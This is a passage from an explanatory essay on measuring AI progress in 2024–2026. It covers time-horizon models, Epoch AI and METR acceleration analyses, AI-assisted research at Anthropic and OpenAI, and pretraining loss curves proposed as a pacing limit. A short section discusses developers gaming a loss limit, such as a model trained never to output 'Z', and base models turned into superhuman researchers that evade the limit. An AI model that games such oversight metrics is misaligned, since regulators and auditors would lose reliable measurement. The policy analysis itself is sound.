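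### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how gains in reliability lengthen horizons. Suppose that an agent has the same chance q of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

P(success) = (1 − q)^t.

This is the exact-match formula for long sums, with minutes in place of digits. The 50% horizon is the half-life of success, the value of t at which the formula gives one half:

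h = log 2 / −log(1 − q) ≈ 0.69/q, if q is small.

| Chance of getting through a minute | Chance of failure per minute | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 1% | 69 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 11.5 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 116 hours |

If developers cut the failure rate to a tenth every year, the horizon grows tenfold every year, about the rate METR now reports. On a chart of the success rate per minute, the same progress would appear as a curve flattening just below 100%. Someone looking at that chart might conclude that progress had nearly stopped, since the success rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points between the last two rows of the table.

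The model explains why small gains in reliability can have large effects on long tasks, but not why the failure rate should fall by a constant proportion. If it fell by a constant amount instead, the horizon would grow faster than any exponential. A failure rate that started at 1% and fell by 0.1 percentage points a month would reach zero after ten months, and the horizon would become infinite.

Taken literally, the model also fits the distribution of failures poorly. If mistakes occurred at random, six attempts at a task with an even chance of success would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Across all the systems and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded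 or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent.

These results suggest that agents mostly fail because a task contains a step they cannot do, so they fail again on the next attempt. The formula can still hold as an average over many tasks. If q is the chance that a minute of work contains such a step, then (1 − q)^t is the share of t-minute tasks without one, and the horizon doubles whenever training halves q.

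## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024 and 2025

The ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024. If the change was abrupt, it can't be the result of measuring progress in points rather than minutes, because a smooth rescaling can't create or remove an abrupt change in slope. It could still come from the tests behind each metric, or from a change in which developer had the best model.

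### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line, which represents steady progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. A third allowed a break at whatever date fitted best. The other five could steepen continuously, and the most extreme of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

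Flexible curves can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the earliest points, measured the curve's errors on later ones (mainly over the next six months), then added one more point and repeated. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-breaking models or all the main releases from three developers.

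On three of the metrics, progress had clearly sped up, and the pair of lines gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one metric, several steadily steepening curves also did well. The study is good evidence against a single straight line but weaker evidence for an abrupt break. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, since few people in early 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

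A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speedup. The three metrics that did show a speedup mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models on them intensively. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

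### The size and date of the break

In a separate analysis that allowed one break in each trend line, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Reasoning models could help explain the April break, even though it came five months before OpenAI released the first ones. A line with one break cannot jump, so it has to steepen early to reach models that are suddenly better. Epoch AI's separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models have slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, and they would meet in April if the reasoning line were 3.3 points higher in September 2024. Part of the early rise was real, though, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, raised the best score by four points in May.

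The slower period before the break is also poorly measured. Epoch AI urges caution about scores from before 2023, which cover nine of the 24 months before April 2024. Its confidence interval for the original GPT-4, from 114.6 to 132.7, is wider than the index's rise over those two years.

### The seam between old and new tests

Lewis explains the bend differently. Both metrics join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones. If the newer tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach them.

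Suppose capability rises by one unit every year. The logarithm of a model's odds of success then rises by one unit a year on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by two units a year on a benchmark with a slope of 2. A statistical method that treats the slopes as equal would show progress doubling when testing moved from the first benchmark to the second.

Epoch AI's method should correct for this because it estimates a slope for each benchmark, but Lewis doubts that it corrects fully. It estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Without a penalty that holds the slopes down, the ratio is about 2. If 2 is correct, the method overstates gains on the new benchmarks, which would make steady progress look 33% faster. Epoch AI found a much larger speedup of 90%.

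Lewis also argues that the new benchmarks changed what the index measures. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In Lewis's view, models did improve quickly in those subjects, but the index treats this as general progress. Epoch AI itself gives a similar warning about tasks that a program can check.

GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, helps to decide between the two arguments. It came out in February 2025 and scored 137.2, five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. Steeper benchmarks should have made both kinds of model appear to improve faster. A shift towards reasoning tests would favour o1, so that explanation fits the scores better.

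The other two indexes fit Lewis's account, but only loosely. Because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, Lewis's account predicts no bend, but so does Epoch AI's explanation. In the mathematics index, only one benchmark dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later ones. The bend in that index looks smaller than the one in the ECI. Lewis takes this as tentative support but admits that it could be wishful thinking.

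METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly short actions from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), and most of the rest come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). The share of tasks that the best models solve starts to grow faster once it passes about 25%, where the short tasks run out. Lewis expects the long tasks to have steeper slopes because each is like a chain of short ones, so small differences in reliability add up.

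That argument is weaker than it looks. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p^n, as with getting every digit of a long sum right. Plotted against p, this curve gets steeper as n grows. But when the curve is plotted against the log odds of success on one step, the kind of scale METR's formula uses, a longer chain mainly moves it to the right. At its midpoint, it is never more than about 39% steeper than the curve for a single step.

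Lewis gives more direct evidence that METR's fitted curves predict more success on short tasks than models achieve, and finds that the trend is steeper when only HCAST tasks are counted. Marking all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes also lowers its time horizon by about 25%, Lewis reports. This happens because METR fits one slope to tasks of every length, so failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

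A drop of 25% is about 0.4 doublings. If a horizon had been doubling every seven months and then grew 40% faster from October 2024 until Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it would gain about 0.9 extra doublings. On this rough estimate, the distortion could account for nearly half of the speedup in the time horizon's growth, if it affects only recent models.

### The same models on different tasks

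METR's revision of its tasks shows how much the choice of tasks matters. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. It more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, although METR had human completion times for only five of those. METR then retested 14 models.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
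|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's measured horizon went from 26 times that of the first GPT-4 to 61 times, though neither model had changed. For the period since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. This is about 20% shorter, which METR calls 20% more rapid progress, but it means a growth rate 26% higher. A 26% change is large compared with the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI found in the time horizon.

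METR also switched to different testing software, but this probably had little effect. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, each model's two horizons were nearly the same (116 and 119 minutes for o3).

The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. With recent growth faster and the long-run average unchanged, the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

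All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, so under Lewis's account the recent trend should be steeper. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity. But the confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), so the revision does not establish that a change between task sets caused the trend to steepen in 2024.

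### The industry frontier and its developers

Most of these trends follow the frontier, meaning the best score any developer has reached by a given date. The frontier can steepen even if every developer improves at a constant rate. If one developer has a score of 130 and gains 6 points a year, and another has 120 and gains 12, the second takes the lead after 20 months and the frontier's slope doubles.

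*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, their combined revenue grows faster, even if neither company's growth rate rises.

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the frontier bent in 2024 because OpenAI's own line did. OpenAI then led for long enough that its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's line did not bend until late 2025. On this view, each company roughly doubled its speed once, and the frontier did not double twice. Scores from Epoch AI support the 2024 part of the argument:

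| Developer | Period | ECI at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 125.8 to 128.3 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 128.3 to 150.0 | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 119.2 to 130.0 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 130.0 to 143.8 | 12.3 |

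The contrast for OpenAI is exaggerated, because the second period includes the jump to reasoning models and the first depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. Starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 would raise the first rate to about 4.5. Anthropic's rate hardly changed. Opus 4.5 then scored 6 points higher than Opus 4.1, released less than four months earlier, but each score is uncertain by about 3 points.

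The scores at which the lines bend also count against a seam as the main cause. A seam lies at a certain level of difficulty, so if it were the main cause, each company's line should bend at about the same score. OpenAI's line bent at around 130, but Anthropic's passed 130 in 2024 without any clear change of speed and bent at around 145.

nostalgebraist suspects that both bends had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which came later at Anthropic. This is plausible, but Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before its line bent. The explanation therefore needs the scale of the training to have mattered more than its introduction, and Anthropic has not published the figures that would show this.

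### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR attributes much of Anthropic's later speed-up to AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

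The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

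The result also depends on which Anthropic models the trend line includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, with no change in speed before or after it. The unreleased models in METR's data rule that out, but a jump and a change of slope can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. Some of the 1.9-fold speedup may therefore reflect a one-off gain from a new class of model.

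METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. That leaves better methods, which could come from AI assistance, hiring or a new training technique. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a major factor, and another favours a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

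In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Computing power also drives progress, and its growth has not sped up, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to speed up researchers four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

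Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which is close to the calculated figure. But this agreement shows only that the explanation is consistent, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling.

Outsiders cannot check METR's main reasons for crediting AI with the faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its conclusion still deserves some weight, since its staff saw the data and took no payment from Anthropic.

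*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a figure redacted from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the private version, an indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

Future scores could help to decide between METR and nostalgebraist, though one year of noisy scores is not enough. If a new training method caused a single bend, Anthropic's line should stay roughly straight at its new slope. If AI assistance with research is the cause, better models should speed up research further, and the line should keep getting steeper unless growing difficulty offsets the effect.

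### Research tasks handed to agents at OpenAI

If AI is speeding up research, it should also be completing more of the work that researchers give it. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

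*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's report as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July and they were changing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar company should show a larger effect. This is weak evidence, because computing power may limit the number of experiments, and AI could still help researchers choose better ones.

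Naam claims that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and have grown faster, which raises a different doubt, this one about the benchmarks. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues report, they would become 3.9 times as long between March and October.

OpenAI's success rates on two- to four-hour tasks do not by themselves show slower growth. The rise from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by 2.85. Converting this into a change in time horizon requires knowing how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table applies METR's formula with three possible slopes for that decline.

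| Effect of doubling a task's length | Growth in horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success fall by a third | 6.0 times | 2.7 months |
| Odds fall by half | 2.9 times | 4.6 months |
| Odds fall by two thirds | 1.9 times | 7.3 months |

The same two success rates can therefore imply either faster or slower growth than the benchmarks do. Success rates for several task lengths would narrow the range, but the tasks may also have changed. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder tasks, including some that would take a person no longer than the old ones. That would hold down the success rate and make the agents' progress look slower than it was.

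A change in the mix of tasks has a similar effect. If researchers assigned equal numbers of monitoring and model-serving tasks, agents with the success rates above would complete 52% of them. If 60% of the tasks were model-serving, the same agents would complete about 47%.

Naam's comparison is more convincing about the size of the gap than about its growth, because modest changes in the choice of tasks are unlikely to produce a factor of 33. OpenAI could measure the growth by giving each new model the same set of past research requests.

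## The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

OpenAI gives its base models one fixed test, and it published the results in November 2026. A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but has had no further training on conversations or tasks. The test measures pretraining loss. In earlier cases, loss changed smoothly while another metric changed abruptly. In these results, the loss curve bends sharply, while the capability indexes show no bend at the same date.

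### OpenAI's measurements

The figures come from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compressing text and predicting it are equivalent tasks, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. A token that the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token that it gave a quarter takes two. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10.

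The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of training. Such code makes a good test because it has never been on the internet, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff who call the codebase their best held-out test and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of an organisation's code.)

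The table combines values from Pachocki's post as reported by the Rupture Brief, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The third column undoes the logarithm to show the probability a model typically assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
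|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | "Further transformative capabilities" |

OpenAI's chart extends to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss. Reasoning in writing before answering does not improve the score because the test measures only how well the base model predicts the next token directly.

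Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a joint slowdown in September. KIberblick presents Pachocki's proposal as an answer to how the pace could be measured.

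Pachocki also names four difficulties, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The scores are hard to compare across companies, they are far removed from tests that could guide action, they don't measure progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

### How sharply the curve bends

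*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, plotted by release date. The fit excludes the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the later rate and nearly three years at the earlier one.

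However, the earlier line summarizes its period poorly. GPT-4 came out about a year after GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. At a slope of 0.022, a drop of about that size would take the whole period from 2022 to February 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out nearly three years later. So the loss of most OpenAI models fell quickly, stalled, and then fell quickly again. The 2026 rate is only about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many times the rate during the stall. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later estimated the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit.

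GPT-4.5, a larger model, is the exception to the stall. Its loss in February 2025 was about the same as GPT-5.5's in April 2026. A chart of only the record-breaking models would therefore show a step down in early 2025, then little change for more than a year, then the rapid fall. The bend would still be there, but it would come later.

### Possible causes of the bend

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI became much faster at improving its base models, through better methods or more computation. The chart does not distinguish between the two because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training computation on that axis.

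Alternatively, OpenAI may have released about two years of research at once, as the pseudonymous commenter gw suggested. *GPT 6*, a page of notes on OpenAI's models, records that in April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-5.5 a new base model in which "maybe two years' worth of research" was "coming to fruition". When GPT-5.5 came out, Pachocki told reporters that recent AI progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

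By a rough calculation, a backlog could explain much of the speed-up. METR's line falls by about 0.12 between February and mid-November 2026, which is seven times the earlier average rate. If the research behind that fall took two years longer than the release dates suggest, the rate was about 0.04 a year, or twice the earlier average. But Brockman was talking about one model, and loss kept falling in the models that followed it. If a backlog is the main cause, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used it up.

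A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary of the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well.

Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would then equal 0.859 with the old tokenizer, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for this, progress before 2026 was faster than it looks, and METR's ratio of seven would shrink to roughly four. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it could not have caused a bend in 2026. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

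The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz, on Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks this is possible but unlikely. Random error probably doesn't explain the shape, because every model was tested on the same code. An unusually easy sample would lower the loss of every model, so much of the error cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's.

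A systematic error is more plausible. The test contains only code, so a developer that trains its models on more code, or on code more like its own, would lower this loss faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data to improve pretraining. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text.

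Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, provides a partial check on OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic uses different test data, so a flaw in OpenAI's small sample would not explain a bend in both curves. A backlog at OpenAI would not explain it either. A real speed-up in pretraining therefore seems likely, but it is probably smaller than a factor of seven, because OpenAI's stall makes the earlier rate unusually low.

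### Effective compute

A fall of 0.1 in loss has no obvious meaning as an amount of progress. Researchers often convert it into effective compute, the computation that an older training method would have needed to reach the same loss. The conversion starts from the power law with a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−a),

where L is the loss, E is the floor, C is the computation, and A and a are positive constants fitted to the older method. Solving for C gives

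C = (A / (L − E))^(1/a).

To find how fast C grows, take logarithms, which gives log C = (1/a) × [log A − log(L − E)], and differentiate with respect to time:

growth rate of C = (rate at which L falls) / (a × (L − E)).

If loss falls in a straight line, the top of this fraction is constant while the bottom shrinks as loss approaches the floor, so the growth rate keeps rising. Effective compute then grows faster than an exponential, even though the loss chart shows steady progress, and the formula makes it infinite when loss reaches the floor. If effective compute grows exponentially instead, the loss curve flattens out.

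The table shows the size of this effect for a loss that falls by 0.156 a year, so each row covers about 7.7 months. The constants are invented, with a set to 0.1 and the floor set to three different values. The value of A does not matter because it cancels when one amount of computation is divided by another.

| Fall in loss | Growth in effective compute, floor of 0 | Floor of 0.3 | Floor of 0.5 |
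|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 3.2 times | 6.2 times | 18 times |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 3.8 times | 9.3 times | 58 times |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 4.7 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the unknown floor, one of Pachocki's four difficulties. A fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.7 is a twelvefold gain if the floor is zero and a thousandfold gain if it is 0.5.

Converting loss into effective compute is a smooth rescaling, so the factor by which growth speeds up at the kink does not depend on any of these constants. Suppose the kink is at a loss of 0.90. With a floor of 0.5, effective compute doubles every 15 months just before the kink and every 2.1 months just after it. With a floor of zero, the doubling times are 34 months and 4.8 months. In both cases the growth rate rises by a factor of 7.1, the same as the ratio between METR's two slopes. METR's ratio therefore applies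 to effective compute as well as to loss, provided that its two lines describe the slopes close to the kink.

Effective compute would be more useful if OpenAI also published how much computation it actually used for each model. Suppose loss fell from 0.9 to 0.8, with a floor of 0.5, and the newer model used four times as much computation. Effective compute would have grown 18-fold, so better methods and data must have contributed a factor of about 4.4. A commenter from METR, quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks loss is a much better measure than computation alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

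### Equal loss and unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve along with a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss, by construction, leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

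OpenAI's models show how much that stage can add. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but, by Kaplan's figures, score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, a later reasoning model, has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149. The 22-point difference from GPT-4o is about a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. Claude Sonnet models also differ in their index scores despite nearly equal losses.

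Loss and index score can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but it is not a reasoning model and scores well below o3 on the index. No curve that converts lower loss into higher capability could fit both models.

The dates of the bends also show that the capability index must depend on something besides loss. OpenAI's line on the index bent upwards in 2024, as nostalgebraist observed, when its loss was almost flat. Its loss bent in 2026, when the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's similar index showed no break. If the index were only a smooth rescaling of loss, the two would have bent at the same time.

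METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models also differ in how effectively they use output tokens, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. Using them better can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between lower loss and better token use, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly.

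These invented figures show how an index could rise in a straight line. In 2025, the index rises by 14 points, 2 from better pretraining and 12 from better use of output tokens. In 2026, it rises by 14 again, but with 8 points from pretraining and 6 from the use of output tokens. Pretraining's contribution has quadrupled, while the slope of the index has stayed the same.

This would explain the data, but it requires one contribution to slow down just as the other speeds up. That could happen if a developer moves staff and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining. Alternatively, a lower loss on code may add little to the benchmark scores in the index. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

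### Loss as a limit

Kaplan's main objection to Pachocki's proposal follows from these comparisons. If developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues partly share this concern, finding it plausible that further training could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

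Developers could also use the waiting time to discover better training methods, as Lorica notes from Kaplan's reply. If the limit were later relaxed, or if one company broke it, those methods would allow rapid catch-up growth. A loss curve under such a limit might therefore stay flat for a year and then drop steeply, even though most of the progress was made during the flat period. Larsen and colleagues consider this a serious weakness but still support the proposal, because a temporary delay is useful and almost every plan for slowing AI lets some kind of progress build up.

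OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss on their own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one can't be compared with 0.76 at the other. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that even on the same text, the figures would depend on the tokenizer and its vocabulary. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret to keep it out of training data, and scoring by character would solve most of the tokenizer problem.

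A limit would also give developers a reason to make their scores look bad. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do on benchmarks, but with a limit, a company could continue only while its measured loss stayed above the limit. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a highly capable model is trained never to produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice this trick, but a subtler change to the training data or the tokenizer might also have a defensible purpose.

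According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggests that evaluators working inside the companies and independent testers could provide outside checks, and that regulatory scrutiny might discourage such gaming.

### Whether a loss curve makes abilities foreseeable

A limit on loss is most useful if people know roughly what models can do at each level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, doubts that anyone does. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes his response to OpenAI's chart, in which he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis.

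The remark continues a debate that Yudkowsky had in 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, because people would already be using a slightly weaker system before each very powerful one arrived. As a concrete test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt changes, and did not think a smooth curve in a quantity such as loss would show in advance when the important abilities would arrive.

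Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a forecast on which they disagreed, but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but it is only slight evidence for a general theory of AI progress. OpenAI's loss curve would not have helped either of them, because the company's released models, except for GPT-4.5, still had about the same loss as GPT-4.

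Taken literally, Yudkowsky's remark in 2026 is a little too strong. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had used training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation to predict the model's loss on internal code. It had also used runs with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict the model's success rate on part of the HumanEval programming test. The forecasts of exam scores by van Adrichem and colleagues are further examples. But all these predictions concern tests that people had already written, and they extrapolate from smaller models trained in similar ways.

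The remark is better supported for broader abilities. After the models existed, Pachocki matched fluent conversation to a loss of 0.99 and new mathematics to 0.76. For the range from 0.68 to 0.70, he predicts only that "further transformative capabilities" will appear, which almost any impressive result would satisfy. A list of specific abilities, each with a loss range and a probability, would be a much better test of whether loss can predict them.

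Those who expect gradual change reasonably reply that a trend can be informative without predicting particular inventions. In 1970, nobody could have predicted the smartphone from the growing number of transistors on a chip, but the trend gave engineers good reason to expect decades of cheaper and more powerful computers, and they planned accordingly. Similarly, a falling loss may show that many new abilities are coming without showing which ones. Weaker versions of an ability may also warn of stronger ones. For example, AI systems won medals in mathematics competitions before they began to solve open research problems.

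The 2026 bend in the loss curve weakens the first part of this reply. Extending the earlier line in February would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.02 by mid-November, but METR's fitted line falls by 0.12. So the loss curve did not reliably predict even the amount of progress in pretraining. However, the bend does not refute Christiano's position, which allows for acceleration, since world output that doubles in four years and then in one year is speeding up. The bend would be stronger evidence against his view if a single model had made most of the gain, but OpenAI's loss fell over a series of releases.

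Setting a limit based on loss means choosing a specific number, and a general expectation of progress is not enough to choose it. If a dangerous ability first appears at a loss of 0.70, a limit of 0.65 comes too late, and the shape of the curve doesn't show where the ability will appear. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about this because they want development to slow down now, whatever the loss of the newest models. Anyone who would prefer to wait until a particular danger is close would have to set the limit using tests of the abilities themselves.

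## Boiling water, thermometers and explosives

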